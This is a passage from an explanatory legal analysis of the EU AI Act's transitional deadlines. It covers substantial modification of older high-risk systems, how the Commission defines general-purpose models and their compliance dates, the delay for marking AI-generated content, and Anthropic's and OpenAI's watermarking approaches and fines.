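Medical device law already uses a similar test. Article 120 of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 lets manufacturers keep selling certain devices approved under older EU directives for a limited time, as long as the devices' design and intended purpose do not change significantly. MDCG 2020-3, a guidance document by the Medical Device Coordination Group, helps manufacturers apply this condition with a decision flowchart and software examples. Under its first edition, from 2020, a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature counted as significant, but a security update or the correction of an error that posed no safety risk did not.

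By the same logic, a hiring program would stay exempt after a security patch but not after a new ranking method. The comparison is limited, though, because older devices were approved under directives they must still meet, which gives authorities a starting point for judging a change. Many old hiring and credit programs have no such history. The device test is also mainly about patient safety, while the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well. Retraining might leave a program's overall accuracy the same but produce more errors for older applicants, and a flowchart for medical software is not designed to detect that. The extra time for older devices is also limited, whereas a private AI system can stay exempt indefinitely, so a lenient reading of "significant" has greater consequences under the AI Act. The comparison works best for AI medical devices, which have been through device approval.

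The Commission plans its own guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Its AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to Schnurr. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification repeat the words "significant changes in their designs" without explaining them, and refer readers to guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission is preparing.

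For now, the closest Commission text on software updates is its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission announced the final version, with 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Under the March draft, the main question was whether an update introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Schnurr recommends using this method for the AI Act but not the thresholds, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only cybersecurity.

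Schnurr also warns against defining "substantial modification" so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the series in which his paper appeared, and a narrow definition would suit companies that update software often. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Without such a check, a provider could replace most of an exempt system over several years through minor updates and keep the exemption.

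### A hiring program from 2027 to 2028

Suppose a vendor first sells a program that ranks job applicants to private employers in March 2027, then changes it several times.

| Event | Is the program exempt afterwards? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| First sale, March 2027 | Yes, because it came before 2 December 2027 | Almost settled; it depends on reading the Chapter III date separately for each class |
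| Retraining on recent applications, October 2027 | Yes, if the retrained version is in customers' hands before the cut-off | Settled by the words "as from that date" |
| Security patch, January 2028 | Yes, if the patch leaves the rankings alone | Inference, with strong support from device and cybersecurity guidance |
| New underlying language model, June 2028 | Probably not, if the rankings change noticeably | Inference; the Act has no threshold |
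| New use for promotions, September 2028 | No, if the new model has already ended the exemption; otherwise disputed | Open, because paragraph 2 and recital 177 differ |

If the vendor finishes the retraining in October but delivers the new version only in January 2028, customers receive it after the cut-off, and the vendor would have to show that the change was not significant. Retraining on the same kind of data is probably not a significant change, but Schnurr notes that even routine retraining can shift performance between demographic groups.

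The new model is the hardest change to judge. Schnurr lists a similar swap, one that significantly affects accuracy, among his ambiguous cases. He would ask whether the initial conformity assessment anticipated the swap, but this program has never had one. Replacing the language model looks like a change in design in the ordinary sense, because the model produces the rankings. But a minor new version that ranks the same test applicants in almost the same order might not be a significant change.

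The effect of the vendor's decision on its customers also depends on how it delivers the program. Employers that installed the old version on their own computers can probably keep using it under the exemption. If the program runs on the vendor's servers, every employer gets the new model on the same day, and those that keep using it take on the Act's duties for deployers even though they changed nothing themselves.

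## Deadlines for general-purpose models and generative systems

Under Article 111(3), the provider of a general-purpose model placed on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not it changes the model in the meantime. An old high-risk system, by contrast, can lose its exemption if it is redesigned. However, providers often update their general-purpose models, so it can be hard to say whether a version released in 2026 is still the model released in 2025.

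### What providers must do, and from when

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to firms that build the model into their own products. Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the documentation or give other firms the information, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

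Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), C(2025) 5045, list its enforcement powers. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider of a model first released in October 2025 therefore had to comply on release, although the Commission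 could not fine it until the following August. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet fine them for failing to meet these duties.

### When an updated model is still the old one

The Commission's guidelines define a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training on a large amount of data that gives it its general abilities. Under paragraph 23, any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release. Paragraph 109 applies the 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A provider can therefore keep improving a model released in early 2025 without having to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 before August 2027.

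The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission wrote that it would base its enforcement on them, so a provider that follows them runs little risk of a fine. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology changes. On 1 May 2026, the download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the July 2025 text.

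An earlier draft of the guidelines was stricter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, published it for public comment in April 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. Under the draft, a new pre-training run always produced a distinct model, and a large update by the same provider could too. For the duties in Article 53, the update had to use more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a third of the amount at which the draft presumed a model to be general-purpose. For the systemic-risk duties, the update had to change the systemic risk significantly, which the AI Office presumed it did above about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Smaller updates produced only new versions of the same model. The final guidelines dropped these thresholds for providers' own updates.

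The Commission argues for the broad definition because the boundaries between models are hard to draw when developers compress models, merge them and train new ones on the outputs of old ones. The definition also makes the duties more demanding once they apply. A provider must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously for as long as the model exists, not just at the first release.

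The drawback is that a much-improved version keeps the later deadline, which is hard to defend given the Commission's reasoning about outside firms. The Commission expects an outside firm's modification to change a model significantly if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the same training should change the model just as much when the original provider does it. The Commission's reason for treating outside firms differently is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how their work will change the systemic risk. A provider can foresee the effects of its own updates and include them in its risk assessment. But the provider of an older model does not have to make that assessment until August 2027, so until then this reason does not justify the different treatment.

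The definition also doesn't make clear how to treat a provider that trains an old model further on as much data as it used the first time. Under paragraph 23 this looks like later development of the same model, but one could also call it another large pre-training run. The provider has a reason to prefer the first description until August 2027.

### An upgrade, an outside modification and a new training run

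Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, and releases it in the EU in June 2025. In 2026 the provider upgrades it, an outside firm modifies it using 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the provider releases another model from a new pre-training run.

| Event | Is the result a new model? | When do the duties apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's upgrade | No | By 2 August 2027 | Paragraphs 23 and 109 of the guidelines |
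| Outside firm's modification | Yes, with the outside firm as its provider | From release | The guidelines set the threshold; the date is an inference |
| New pre-training run | Yes | From release | Inference from paragraph 23; the April 2025 draft was explicit |

The provider would have until August 2027 to comply, regardless of the size of its upgrade. Even if the upgrade also used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, only the outside firm would have to comply at once. Under the April 2025 draft, the AI Office would have presumed that an upgrade of this size created a distinct model, so the provider would have had to comply on release.

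The outside firm becomes a provider because it used more than a third of the original training compute, in this case 1 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission treats this threshold as an indication that the modification meets the actual test, which is whether it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The firm's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only its own modification. However, the modified model is in the systemic-risk group because the original is, so the firm must also notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

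The guidelines do not specify which deadline applies to the outside firm. It probably has no extra time, because it first placed the modified model on the market in 2026. The original provider's deadline does not change.

The threshold is lower for a firm that cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original training took. For a model in the systemic-risk group, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, a firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations would become a provider if the original developer kept its compute figure secret, but not if the developer published it. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold then, but it expected more to do so as firms use more compute to modify models.

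### What providers of older models do not have to undo

Developers trained many older models before the Act required them to document their data or adopt a copyright policy. Under paragraph 111 of the guidelines, they do not have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" material where this is impossible for past actions, where some information about the training data is unavailable, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and training summary.

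For example, a developer may have copied a publisher's articles in 2023 after the publisher had reserved its rights. If the developer can no longer remove the articles' influence from the model, the publisher can expect an explanation by August 2027 but not a retrained model. The guidelines concern only the AI Act, so the publisher can still sue under copyright law.

### Older models still in use

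Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, has the 2027 deadline. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still lists it among the supported models as of 3 December 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can stay in use even longer. Examples are DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which puts it above the systemic-risk threshold.

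A model's name and release date do not always show which deadline applies. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 but built it on the base model of V3, which came out in December 2024. Under the Commission's definition, V3.1 probably counts as the same model as V3. Many companies do not disclose whether a new version comes from a new pre-training run, so outsiders often cannot tell whether its provider should already be complying.

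This also makes it harder to judge whether a provider is late with its training summary, because a missing summary is not yet a breach for a model with the 2027 deadline.

### The four-month delay for marking

Article 111(4) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2) for generative systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to comply as soon as they were placed on the market. The European Parliament and Council explained in recital 38 of the 2026 amendment that providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market.

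The other duties in Article 50 were not delayed. Pubaffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, which reprints a Commission announcement from June 2026, lists those that began on 2 August. Chatbot users must be told they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest need clear labels. So in October 2026, a company that published a deepfake had to label it, even if it had used an older image generator whose output did not yet have to be marked.

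According to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, the Commission confirmed that content generated before 2 August 2026 does not need a label under the new rules.

Paragraph 4 does not settle what happens when a provider puts a new model into an old system. A company that added a new model to its existing chatbot in September 2026 could argue that the chatbot was still an old system and had until December to start marking its output. Anthropic did not rely on this argument and committed to marking the output of every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August. The question now matters only for output that providers left unmarked between August and December, but it could still arise because the AI Office has five years to penalise a breach.

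### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Images and other files can carry a mark in their metadata, but plain text has no metadata. Developers instead mark text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that readers do not notice but a detection program can find. Anthropic uses both methods. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic's text watermark adds no hidden characters and cannot be traced to a person or conversation.

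By 3 December, the day after the deadline, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that mark their text, including several older ones. The marks apply worldwide, including when customers use the models through other companies' cloud services. But for six of the models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Anthropic was still working on marks for other models from before August 2026. If any of these still produced unmarked text for EU users in the Claude app, Anthropic had missed the deadline.

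OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, it described a phased approach and called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. It had already released public tools for identifying images and audio from its models. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported that OpenAI would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models could choose whether to turn the watermark on.

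That choice does not exempt these developers from the marking duty. Article 50(2) applies to the provider of the generative system, so a firm that sells its own chatbot built on an OpenAI model is probably responsible for marking the chatbot's text. Anthropic watermarks text for such firms by default but advises them to assess their own duties under Article 50.

Critics object that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's voluntary code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

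Detection is a more serious problem. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test results. With a target of at most 1% false alarms, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. The watermark can help identify text that people copy unchanged, but a student or propagandist who rewrites some of it will usually escape detection. This weakness does not necessarily put OpenAI in breach, because Article 50(2) requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible.

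### Fines for missing marks

The maximum fine for breaching the marking duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Jonniaux (2026) mentions fines of up to €35 million in *AI Act*, a French news article published the day before the deadline, but that figure applies to breaches of the Act's prohibitions, which now cover apps that undress people in photographs.

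The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including ChatGPT and Claude. Under the 2026 amendment, the Office can order such a provider to comply and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the provider does. National authorities supervise most other generative systems, such as a chatbot that a small firm builds on another company's model.
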